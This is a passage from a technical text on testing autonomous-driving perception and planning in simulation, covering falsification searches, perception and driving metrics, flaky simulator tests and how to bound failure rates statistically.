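Temporal logic can also describe sequences of events. In 2019 Tuncali and colleagues used it to forbid jerky driving. Under their rule, the car must not release the brake three times, each within 0.5 seconds of the last, after braking with more than half the available force. They tested the rule in a scene where the ego vehicle and an oncoming car both turn left. After 232 simulations, the search found a run in which the car released its brakes at 5.46, 5.60 and 5.85 seconds, although no collision was imminent.

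Conditions that are either true or false give a search less guidance. Another of the 2019 requirements was that a sensor must detect a visible object within a set time. A detection gap just over the limit and one three times as long both violate it, and the rules in the table don't rank one above the other. A requirement that limits the error in an object's estimated position guides the search better, because the score varies with the size of the error.

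### Falsification and near misses

Falsification looks for the scenario parameters $p$ with the lowest robustness value:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\ \rho(p).$$

If the minimum found is below zero, the search has found a failure. Otherwise, a failing scenario may still exist, and no algorithm can determine in general whether one does.

Driving simulators rarely provide gradients, so most searches work by trial and error. Simulated annealing, the method in the 2018 tests, changes the current scenario slightly and runs the result. It moves to the new scenario if the score is lower, and with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$ if the score is higher by $\Delta$. The temperature $T$ falls during the search. With $T = 1$, the search accepts a scenario with a score 0.5 higher 61% of the time, and with $T = 0.1$ less than 1% of the time. It can therefore leave an unpromising region early on, and later it stays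 near the best scenario it has found.

These searches rely on similar scenarios having similar scores. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems and found that most lacked the consistency that test methods assume, such as passing the easier versions of a test after passing a harder one. With such a system, a failing scenario can be surrounded by scenarios that the system passes by a wide margin, so the scores don't guide the search towards the failure.

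The lowest score is also not always the most useful. In the braking example, the car needs 7.5 metres to stop, or 10 if the detector misses the pedestrian for a further 0.3 seconds. If the search can vary how far ahead she steps out, minimising the robustness value pushes that distance towards zero, where no detector could prevent the collision. Minimising the absolute value, $|\rho(p)|$, leads to about 10 metres, where the car either just stops in time or just touches her. With faultless detection, it would have stopped 2.5 metres short.

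Tuncali and colleagues call these "glancing" cases and value them because they mark the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. +0.1 and −0.1 have the same absolute value, so the search may return a run that the car passed.

### Three searches of the jaywalking scene

Collisions were easy to find in the jaywalking scene because the controller was so simple. Tuncali and colleagues therefore compared search strategies by how close they came to a near miss. Each strategy had 20 trials of 200 simulations:

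| Strategy | First 47 simulations | Other 153 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | All sixteen parameters at random | The same |
| Covering array and random search | The covering array | Positions and walking speed at random |
| Covering array and simulated annealing | The covering array | Positions and walking speed by annealing |

After running the covering array, both combined strategies started from the test with the score nearest zero. They kept its colours, car models and fog setting, varied only the two starting positions and the walking speed, and moved on to the next-best test after 50 simulations. Each trial's result was its score nearest zero. On average, the covering array with annealing came closest to zero, followed by the covering array with random search and then purely random search.

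The two combined strategies differed only in their use of annealing, so the gap between their results is decent evidence that annealing helps. The covering array's contribution is less clear. Purely random search changed all sixteen parameters in every run, while the other strategies picked a promising case and refined it. Refinement might have worked just as well after 47 random tests, but the team didn't try that. The comparison also counts only one close call per trial, so it doesn't show which strategy finds the most failures or the most varied ones.

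In the team's 2019 tests, the search found violations at a much lower rate than a fixed set of tests. The scene was similar, with the ego vehicle driving at 10 to 30 metres per second. A covering array of 195 tests included every combination of three values for the four parameters that seemed most critical, such as the two speeds, and every pair for the rest. The car violated the no-collision requirement in 67 of those tests (34%). Annealing then found five more violations in 300 simulations (1.7%), though it had a harder task because it started from seven tests that the car had passed. Still, if a third of a fixed set of tests ends in a crash, engineers have many failures to fix before they need a search.

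### Crashes that better perception would not prevent

A search that can move other road users freely will find many crashes that are not the ego vehicle's fault. Li and colleagues collected several counts of such crashes. A manual analysis attributed 151 of the 192 crashes found by the search tool AV-Fuzzer to the other vehicles. For DriveFuzz, another search tool, the count was 10 of 31. In a test that placed vehicles at random and kept their speeds constant, all 1,109 crashes were the other vehicles' fault.

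Li and colleagues recommend short scenarios in which the ego vehicle has to give way and everyone else obeys the traffic rules, so that any crash is the ego vehicle's fault. This is too strict for testing perception. Jaywalkers break the rules, so the recommendation would exclude the jaywalking scene and the situation in which the Uber vehicle killed a woman in Tempe.

Filtering failures by whether the crash was avoidable works better. The tester can rerun each failing scenario with the simulator's true list of objects in place of the perception system's output. If the car still crashes, the planner or controller caused the crash, or it was physically unavoidable. If the car stops in time, better perception would have prevented the crash.

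Tuncali's team built a weaker check into one of their 2019 requirements, which forbids a sensor fault from leading to a collision:

$$\square\,\neg\Big(\square_{[0,\,t_1]}\big(\text{visible} \wedge \text{badly detected} \wedge \neg\,\text{collision}\big) \;\wedge\; \lozenge_{(t_1,\,t_2]}\,\text{collision}\Big).$$

In words, the system must never fail to detect a visible object, or badly misjudge its position, for a period of length $t_1$ and then have the car collide with that object before time $t_2$. The team point out that a violation shows only that the collision followed the fault, not that the fault caused it, since the car might have hit the pedestrian anyway.

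In the covering array, 67 tests violated this requirement, and 67 violated the plain ban on collisions. Every violation of the sensor requirement includes a collision, so these must be the same 67 tests, and poor detection preceded every crash. Simulated annealing found 12 more violations when searching for crashes that followed a sensor fault, but only five more when searching for crashes of any kind. The more specific requirement may have guided the search better, but each search was run only once, with 300 simulations, so the difference could be chance.

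The sensor requirement is most useful in scenes where crashes are easy to cause. In one such scene, the ego vehicle turns left while an oncoming car runs a red light, often too fast to avoid. The search took 58 simulations to find a run that violated the sensor requirement. In that run, the ego vehicle estimated the oncoming car's position incorrectly, predicted no collision, and braked too late.

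### Evolving scenarios

An evolutionary search runs a population of scenarios, scores them, and selects the most dangerous as parents. Crossover combines parts of two parents, such as the fast pedestrian from one and the parked van from the other. Mutation makes small random changes. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

If the score is the distance to a collision, the population soon fills up with variants of one crash. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, using Baidu's Apollo system with two other cars on a straight road. AV-Fuzzer found an average of 302 crashes in 1,600 simulations, but they were of only five types. This happens because the search always selects scenarios that are already close to a crash as parents and discards those that could develop into a different crash.

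Their own method first looks for conflicts, meaning that the ego vehicle and another car reach the same place within 3 seconds of each other. It favours scenarios with many conflicts, however far they are from a crash. After several generations, it takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn each one into a collision, for example by making the other car brake just before the two paths meet. Chen and colleagues also ran the method with parts removed, and compared it with another evolutionary tool, MOSAT:

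| Search | Crashes | Types of crash |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |
| Conflicts first, then crashes | 310 | 11 |
| The same without the conflict stage | 197 | 7 |
| Without the conflict stage, and with random mutations | 123 | 4 |

This comparison is more informative than the 2018 one because its last two rows show that both the conflict stage and the targeted mutations matter. The researchers sorted crashes into their own types, based on the cars' paths and manoeuvres, so a stricter definition of a type would change the counts. But duplicates are common. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 crashes found by another tool, DoppelTest, in which only four were distinct. The rest differed only in objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's driving.

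These tools change how other cars move but not how they look, which suits a test of the planner. The PerturbationDrive library includes an evolutionary search aimed at perception. Each test combines four numbers: how many turns the road has, how sharply it bends, which perturbation alters the camera image, and how strongly. The search can so find a blur that is harmless on a straight road but makes the car run off the road at a sharp bend.

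An evolutionary search works best if neighbouring values have similar effects, but perturbation types such as "blur" and "snow" have no natural order. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked 49 perturbations by how much they degraded the driving of a DAVE-2 network in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. In the 2025 benchmark, snow did far more harm in Udacity than in Donkey Car, so a single ranking may not suit both simulators.

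The scoring is also puzzling, because the search looks for runs in which the car strays far from the centre of its lane but also favours a long time to failure, which counts against a perturbation that throws the car off the road at once. By default, the search runs 50 generations of 75 tests, or 3,750 simulations, which is half of the "up to 7,500" that Leonhard and colleagues give. The larger figure would be right if each generation needed 150 simulations, but they don't explain it. At 30 seconds per test, the two figures amount to about 31 and 62 hours of simulated driving. They report no failures found by this search, so its value is unproven.

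### Looking for what the perception system misses

Another option is to score the perception system's output directly, as the fuzzing tool SimsV does. Fuzzing means feeding software large numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used SimsV on Apollo's camera and lidar. SimsV starts with a scene that contains one obstacle, then randomly adds, removes, swaps, turns or moves an obstacle, or changes its speed. If the new scene scores better than the old one, SimsV keeps it for further changes.

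Pham and colleagues tried two scores to guide the fuzzing. One was the average number of obstacles that Apollo failed to detect. The other was the number of neurons in the detection networks that became active for the first time, on the theory that unusual activity exposes untested behaviour. However, 300 scenes raised the share of active neurons in the lidar network only from 81% to 83%. The two scores also led to differently arranged scenes, so activating new neurons is not a substitute for looking for missed obstacles. They report no unguided fuzzing for comparison, so the study doesn't show that either score beat random changes.

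SimsV exposed weaknesses in Apollo's perception. With camera and lidar combined, Apollo detected a typical car in 80% of images but a typical pedestrian in only 30%. In the median run it found 60% of the obstacles, which Pham and colleagues mistakenly describe as missing six out of ten. Each of the 1,200 runs lasted five seconds. The team then let the runs with the most worrying errors near the car's path continue for up to 45 seconds.

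They report bad outcomes in 11 runs, but the outcomes they list add up to 13: eight collisions, one needless stop and four cases in which the car ended up in the wrong place without a collision. At least one of the counts is probably wrong. The individual cases are more useful than the totals. Apollo drove into a deer that it never detected, but it avoided a pedestrian of normal height in the same position. In another run, it detected a pedestrian in only 45% of images during the four seconds before the crash, and did so reliably only in the last half second.

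In several of the runs, perception was only part of the problem. Apollo sometimes planned a path so close to a pedestrian that a slight wobble could cause a collision even if it had detected her. In other runs it detected the pedestrian late and slowed down, but then followed her across the road instead of waiting, and ended up in the wrong lane or against the kerb. A better detector would have given the planner more time but would not have made it wait. An engineer who looked only at the missed detections might retrain the network without fixing the planner.

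### The mildest errors that cause a crash

A planner should be able to cope with small perception errors. To find out whether it does, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the best perception that still leads to a crash. They altered the list of objects that the planner receives. If $m$ is a standard score for the quality of that list and $r$ is the safety margin of the resulting run, the task is to

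$$\text{maximise } m \quad \text{subject to} \quad r < 0.$$

The search starts from a run with perfect perception. It deletes each other vehicle in turn to see which omissions cause a crash. For each vehicle whose omission does, it searches for the shortest period of missed detections that still causes a crash, halving the interval each time. Finally, it restores some of the detections with small errors in position and direction, and keeps a change if the car still crashes and the perception score has risen.

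Simulation takes the most time, so the search first uses the previous run to estimate the perception score for each proposed change. From each set of changes, it discards those that would lower the score and simulates only one of the rest. Tommaso Dreossi's team did the opposite, keeping the cases that looked suspect on static images. This also saves time, but it can discard an error that looks trivial in an image and is fatal if it occurs at the wrong moment. Tuncali's team avoided this risk by searching on closed-loop behaviour from the start.

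Sadeghi and colleagues found several such errors. In a left turn across traffic, the car crashed after the perception system missed one of 390 detections and misplaced the others by an average of 6 centimetres. Before tuning, the search for the shortest gap had needed 48 missed detections. Across five scenarios, most of the errors that caused crashes scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on real recordings. When the car was only following another vehicle in its lane, the search needed worse perception to cause a crash, probably because the task is easier.

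A crash after one missed detection suggests a weakness in the planner or the tracker more than in the detector. Some of the errors misled the tracker about a vehicle's movement by shifting its position a little further in each image. The search is useful for finding such weaknesses, but it does not show that they are common. The team had tuned their driving system until 100 random samples of realistic errors per scenario caused no collision. When they made small random changes to the harmful errors, most of the crashes soon disappeared.

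Even so, the harmful errors were quite likely according to a statistical model of the detector. Both findings can be true, because an outcome can be more likely than almost any other and still be rare when there are very many possible outcomes. Suppose a detector has 390 chances to miss an object and a 1% chance of missing it each time, independently. The most likely single outcome is no misses, with a probability of 2%. The next most likely is one miss at one particular moment, which happens about once in 5,000 runs.

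### Test agents built on language models

Language models can also propose new tests. In 2026 Gu and colleagues divided the work among three software agents. The first uses the language model GLM-5-Turbo to propose a traffic scenario and a perception fault. The second compares a run with the fault to the same run without it to determine whether the fault changed the outcome. The third uses the shared results to select which scenarios to develop further. The second and third agents follow fixed rules instead of using a language model.

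The team tested a simple rule-based driver on a motorway and at a roundabout. These are the failures per 100 scenarios:

| Agents | Motorway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| All three, sharing their results | 52 | 52 |
| Proposing and checking only, without sharing | 14 | 58 |
| Proposing only | 12 | 38 |

Coordination made a large difference on the motorway, but there is too little data to tell whether it made any at the roundabout. Each set-up had 50 rounds, so if each round produced one scenario, the gap between 58% and 52% is three failures. The experiment doesn't measure the value of the language model, because all three set-ups used it. A fourth set-up that proposed scenarios at random would have tested that. The simulator has no camera or lidar, so the agents could not have found perception failures, such as a pedestrian the vehicle misses because of their jacket.

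### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

In these studies, 34% of Tuncali's covering-array tests, 19% of AV-Fuzzer's runs and 52% of the scenarios from Gu's three agents ended in failure. None of these percentages estimates how often a car would fail on the road. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the car fails in scenario $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. If $p(x)$ is the probability of meeting that scenario on the road, and $q(x)$ is the share of simulations that the search spends on it, then

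$$\text{failure rate on the road} = \sum_x p(x)\,F(x), \qquad \text{share of failures found} = \sum_x q(x)\,F(x).$$

A good search makes $q$ large wherever the car fails, so its failure rate is meant to be much higher than the rate on the road. Suppose the car fails only when a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out from behind a van in low sun, which happens once in 100,000 crossings. A search that runs this scenario in half its simulations has a 50% failure rate, which is 50,000 times the rate on the road.

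Importance sampling, a statistical method that Li and colleagues discuss, can correct this by weighting each result by $p(x)/q(x)$. In the example, each failure would count for 0.00002, and the average over all simulations would be one in 100,000. But the tester has to know both probabilities. In a directed search, $q$ changes after every result and is rarely known, and the search may never visit some kinds of scene. Good estimates of $p$ are scarce too. Li and colleagues criticise the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, for adding up failures without accounting for how often the tested situations occur.

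The share of failures is also a poor way to compare two versions of the same software. The search adapts to each version, so it may find a few remaining faults in the new one and run most of its simulations on them. A safer version can then have a higher share of failures than the old one.

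## Measuring performance

The share of tests that fail in a directed search doesn't show which of two software versions is safer, so testers need other measures. Some measure the accuracy of the perception system's bounding boxes, and others measure how well the vehicle then drives. The two kinds can rank the same systems differently.

### Scoring boxes

A tester first has to decide which of the detector's boxes match real objects. The usual criterion is intersection over union, the area that the detected and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10 × 10 boxes offset horizontally by 2 share an area of 80 and together cover 120, so their intersection over union is 0.67. Offset by 5, they share 50 and cover 150, which gives 0.33. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, so even the detection that is off by 2 fails and counts as two errors, a false detection and a missed object.

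Precision and recall follow from the numbers of true detections (TP), false detections (FP) and missed objects (FN):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Precision and recall both depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more objects but also returns more false boxes. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose an image shows four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes which, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Each pedestrian found adds 0.25 to recall. The first two boxes contribute 0.25 × 1 each. The next correct box contributes 0.25 × 0.75, because three of the four boxes so far are right. The fourth pedestrian is never found and contributes nothing,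 so average precision is about 0.69. Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over classes such as cars and cyclists.

Overlap is a harsh criterion for small objects. Seen from above, a pedestrian is perhaps 0.6 metres wide, so a box placed 0.6 metres off to the side has no overlap with the pedestrian, although a car would probably still brake for it. The same error along the length of a 4.5-metre car leaves an overlap of 0.76. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, describe an alternative from the nuScenes dataset that matches boxes by the distance between their centres. The nuScenes detection score gives half its weight to average precision computed with this matching and half to errors in properties such as position, size, direction and speed.

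### What box scores leave out

In the example, average precision is 0.69 whether the missed pedestrian is 60 metres away on the pavement or 8 metres ahead in the road. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, criticise the measure for leaving out where road users are, which way they face and the surroundings.

The order of the images doesn't affect the score either, so 30 scattered misses lower it as much as 30 in a row. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore combined the nuScenes score with an equally weighted penalty for the longest gap in an object's track. This change can reverse a ranking. Of two sets of errors that each caused a crash, the one in an overtaking scene had a higher ordinary score than the one in a lane-following scene (0.89 against 0.79) but a lower modified score (0.74 against 0.85).

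Many missed detections also don't matter because the car had no need to react. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses the simulator's ground truth to find the moments when the car had to brake. It counts missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions separately, because a car that brakes for everything never misses a required stop. The tests cover 155 routes in CARLA, with three versions of the traffic on each. A route follower steers without information about other road users, so differences between runs come from perception and braking.

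### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Another approach is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much its plan changes. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) does this with a planner that gives probabilities for the car's future positions. If $p_t$ is that distribution at time $t$, the score is

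$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t(\cdot \mid \text{true objects})\,\big\|\,p_t(\cdot \mid \text{detected objects})\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. To simplify, suppose the planner only chooses between braking and driving on. It brakes with probability 0.9 if it has the true objects and 0.1 if the detector has missed a pedestrian in the road. The divergence is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9} = 1.76$. If missing someone far away on the pavement changes the probability of braking from 0.05 to 0.04, the divergence is about 0.001.

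People who compared detection errors agreed with this metric significantly more often than with the standard ones. That supports the idea behind the metric but doesn't show that it predicts crashes.

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights each error by how sensitive the vehicle's plan is to the road user concerned. This works best for small errors in position. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, how the plan responds to a shift of a few centimetres in her position may be a poor guide to the harm.

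Scores of this kind also depend on the planner. If a planner never reacts to cyclists, the score does not change when the perception system misses them. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends verifying the planner first and comparing scores only when they come from the same planner.

Schreier's team tested how well such metrics predict driving. They trained eight lidar detection networks and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. Each detector fed the same tracker and planner on 36 busy routes in CARLA. The planner-based metrics were the average and final distances between the path planned from the detections and the path planned from the true objects. These are the strengths of the correlations, ignoring their signs:

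| Metric | With driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Change in planned path, average | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by direction | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in planned path, final point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-based metrics did no better than plain average precision, perhaps because a change in the planned path can be harmless. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, which also rewards finishing the route.

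With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.852 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the order of the top few metrics is uncertain. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores from the drives themselves, so a detector that led the car into difficult scenes was scored on those scenes. This may have made the correlations stronger than they would be on a fixed set of recordings. The experiment didn't include the metric based on probabilities.

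A planner can fail even with perfect detection. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners drove for 16 seconds at a time and succeeded if they avoided at-fault collisions, rule violations, stalling and leaving the road. When they received the true objects within the cameras' view, one succeeded in 89.7% of the events and the other in 56.8%. Without the 56.8% figure for comparison, a tester who saw the second planner succeed 50% of the time with a real detector might blame perception for failures that came mostly from planning.

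### Scoring the drive

System-level metrics measure what the vehicle does. The collision count is the most direct, but it includes both touches at walking pace and fatal impacts, so impact speed should also be reported. Lane departures are determined from the car's position and the widths of the car and lane. For example, a 1.8-metre-wide car leaves a 3.5-metre-wide lane when its centre is more than 0.85 metres from the middle of the lane.

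Collisions are rare in a good system, so testers also measure how close the car came to one. Time to collision is the distance $d$ to another road user divided by the closing speed $v$. At 20 metres and 10 metres per second, it is 2 seconds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, use a version that includes the relative acceleration $a$, which is positive if the closing speed is rising:

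$$t = \frac{-v + \sqrt{v^2 + 2ad}}{a}.$$

If the car ahead brakes so that $a = 4$ metres per second squared, the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds. If the ego vehicle brakes so that $a = -3$, the square root has no real value, so the two won't collide. Neither version is enough by itself. For example, a car following 2 metres behind another at the same speed on a motorway has an infinite time to collision.

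Tests usually measure ride smoothness by checking whether acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning rate stay within set limits. One of BridgeSim's two comfort scores uses limits of 4.89 m/s² for acceleration, 8.37 m/s³ for jerk and 0.95 rad/s for turning rate. Braking at 7 m/s² to avoid the pedestrian would exceed the acceleration limit. The recorded human drivers scored only 71 out of 100 on this measure, so a low comfort score isn't evidence of danger.

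Benchmarks often combine several measures into one number, and the weights can be odd. Under one set of rules, the CARLA driving score falls by 30% each time the car drives too slowly. Doing so twice therefore reduces the score to 49% of its original value, slightly lower than the 50% for hitting a pedestrian.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Open-loop tests are fast. Schreier's team needed about four minutes to calculate a detector's detection metrics and three days to test it on the road network in CARLA. With the planner fixed, the detection scores correlated well with the driving results, but predicting how well a whole driving system will perform is harder.

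A common open-loop measure for planning is the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took in the recording. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes an openly released driving model, explains that a model can do well on recordings but drive badly, because a car's current speed is usually a good prediction of its speed over the next few seconds. A model that just keeps its speed fits most of the data, but it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

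*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives structural reasons for the disagreement. Tests on recorded data keep the system in situations that an expert driver reached, and penalise safe choices that differ from the expert's. Other road users usually don't react to the system, and the tests may not show the effects of the controller and the simulator's physics.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. Among seven systems, UniAD had the smallest path error, 0.73, but a closed-loop driving score of only 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 and the best driving score, 65.89. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving scores, but the values in their table give −0.14. With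 seven systems, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The NAVSIM benchmark's score predicts better. It doesn't compare the plan with the human's path but checks it against the recorded scene:

$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5\,(\text{time to collision}) + 2\,(\text{comfort}) + 5\,(\text{progress})}{12}.$$

Among eight systems, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90:

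| System | NAVSIM score | Progress part | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

SafeDrive is the clearest exception, with the best collision result of the eight in open loop but only fifth place in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which led to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful for two reasons. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both ranked above it in closed loop, and the team itself says that the closed-loop rules used for this table leave slow driving out of the driving score.

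In *BridgeSim*, Zhao and colleagues compared published driving models more directly by running them in closed loop in a single simulator with the same controllers. They used 421 scenes from NAVSIM. Each drive lasted 8 seconds, and the model made a new plan every half second. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average quality of the driving.

DiffusionDriveV2 was trained with reinforcement learning to improve on the open-loop results of an earlier model, DiffusionDrive, but this apparently made its driving worse. It scores higher than the original in NAVSIM, but in BridgeSim it scored 29.81 against 43.29 and completed 46% of the route instead of 61%. It also scored lower when the other cars reacted to it (31.94 against 45.30) and when they drove aggressively (28.17 against 38.68).

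Part of the drop may instead come from unfamiliar images. Both models learned from real camera images, but BridgeSim redraws the recorded scenes with its own graphics, and the newer model may cope less well with the change. Zhao's team recovered much of the loss from unfamiliar images by adjusting the models' internal image features. They consider the mismatch between the training objective and closed-loop driving the larger problem.

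Their other result avoids this difficulty because they calculated both kinds of score in BridgeSim. The correlation between the two fell rapidly once drives lasted longer than 4 seconds, the period the open-loop score covers. This result comes from only a few models, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single value. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance model openpilot to closed-loop driving, also reports that open-loop scores are only a weak indicator of closed-loop ability.

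*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing, since closed-loop simulation can be unrealistic or require a lot of computation. For now, open-loop scores are useful for discarding weak candidates, but ranking candidates that perform similarly requires closed-loop runs.

### When the same test gives different results

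In closed-loop testing, a car may pass a test and then fail an identical rerun. Engineers call such tests flaky. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin reran the 220 scenarios of a standard benchmark in CARLA without changing the scenario or the driving system. The verdict changed between runs in 43.6% of the scenarios. The requirement not to hit other vehicles was among the most affected.

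Testers add some randomness deliberately, such as making a simulated lidar occasionally lose points. They can repeat it exactly by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Unintended randomness is a problem in CARLA because it runs on a game engine, which does many calculations in parallel and doesn't guarantee their order. The resulting tiny differences grow as the car reacts to them. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) recommends measuring the largest difference between road users' paths across identical runs before trusting a simulator.

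Other set-ups are much less flaky. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, Osikowicz and colleagues found only 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000. They also used a different driving system and simpler scenes, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports flakiness of 1% to 5% in another set-up, depending on the definition of failure.

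*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flakiness can mislead randomised test generation. It can also mislead a directed search. If a search tries 200 scenarios that each fail 5% of the time, it will find about ten failures, and at least nine of those will probably pass on a rerun. All 200 scenarios share the same failure rate, so the search has not shown that those ten are more dangerous than the rest.

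*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in more than one simulator and prioritizes results on which the simulators agree. This helps filter out faults specific to one simulator, but simulators can also agree by chance. If a test fails half the time in each of two simulators, one run in each will give the same result half the time.

Repeated runs are the more general remedy. A scenario that fails 20% of the time will pass five runs in a row with probability $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$. Fourteen runs reduce that probability to below 5%.

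Comparisons between systems also need repeated runs. Wang's team found that the closed-loop driving score varies by about 5 points between runs of the same model, and most published values come from single runs. If 5 points is the standard deviation, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{2}$, or 7.1 points. VADv2's 2.3-point lead over Hydra-NeXt is therefore weak evidence that it performs better. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with any confidence would take at least eight runs of each system.

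### From runs to a failure rate

Kalra and Paddock's formula for miles without a death also works for test runs. Rearranged, it gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a car passing all $n$ independent runs:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If none of $n$ independent simulation runs fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. The bound is 9.5% for 30 runs, 1.5% for 200 and 0.3% for 1,000. One failure in 200 runs raises it to 2.35%.

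The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the tests. Two hundred runs without a failure in dry daylight don't bound the failure rate in fog. The bound also doesn't apply to tests from a covering array or a directed search, because those tests are not drawn at random.

Test runs can easily fail to be independent. If a tester runs 20 scenarios ten times each and the simulator produces the same result every time a scenario is repeated, the 200 runs contain only 20 independent results, and the bound is 13.9% instead of 1.5%. Repeating a scenario shows how reliably the car handles that scenario, but new scenarios are needed to measure how it handles the rest of the distribution.

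The runs must also be new to the developers. In Sadeghi's tests, 100 collision-free samples per scenario would normally put an upper limit of 3.0% on each scenario's failure rate, but the team had tuned the system on those samples, so a valid limit would have required a fresh set. Even a valid 3% limit would not have ruled out the rare failures that the team's search later found.

Importance weighting can correct the estimate when the tests over-represent some conditions. Suppose fog occurs in 1% of real drives but in half of 400 tests. The car fails in 20 of the 200 foggy runs and in one of the 200 clear ones. The raw failure rate is 5.25%. Each foggy run should count for $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ and each clear run for $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$, so the corrected rate is

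$$\frac{20 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 1.98}{400} = 0.6\%.$$

The single failure in clear weather accounts for 83% of this estimate. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.1%. The extra foggy runs were good for finding faults, but a precise overall rate would have required more runs in clear weather.

### What to report

A figure such as "99.5% safe" is useless without a description of the tests behind it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues against calling a system the best without naming the evaluation protocol. Hydra-NeXt's driving score, for example, is 65.89 under one set of CARLA rules and 73.86 under another. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for reporting each component separately, since one experiment can combine real sensors with simulated traffic, or simulated sensors with real traffic. KE:SAI goes further than most by publishing its code, its trained model and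 a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones.

For the jaywalking scene, an invented but usable report might read as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and simulator | Exact versions and settings; camera and traffic simulated, driving computer real |
| Source of the tests | 200 scenarios drawn at random from a published scenario program, none used in development |
| Conditions | 10% fog, the rest clear; no rain or darkness |
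| Definition of failure | Any contact with the pedestrian while the car is moving |
| Result | One failure in 200 runs, or 0.5%; 95% upper bound 2.35% |
| Severity | Impact at 13 km/h; shortest time to collision in each passing run |
| Repeatability | 20 of the scenarios run ten times each; two changed verdict |
| Perception | Recall within 40 metres; longest run of missed images before the crash |
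| Reference run | No contact in the failing scenario with the true object list |
| Missing results | Three simulator crashes, listed separately and not counted as passes |
| Agreement with real vehicles | Not tested |

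## Whether simulated failures happen on real vehicles

The last row of the sample report lists agreement with real vehicles as "Not tested", so the report's failure rate covers only the simulated car. The real car might hit a pedestrian in a scenario where the simulated car stopped (false confidence), or stop in one where the simulated car hit her (a false alarm). Engineers tend to discover false alarms because they investigate failures, but few people investigate passes, so false confidence can last until the car is in traffic.

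Stricter pass criteria in simulation catch more real failures but also reject more cars that would have been fine. For example, a test might require the simulated car to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian rather than just avoid touching her. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend stricter criteria where false confidence would do more harm than false alarms, provided that testers report the extra false alarms.

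### Five kinds of gap

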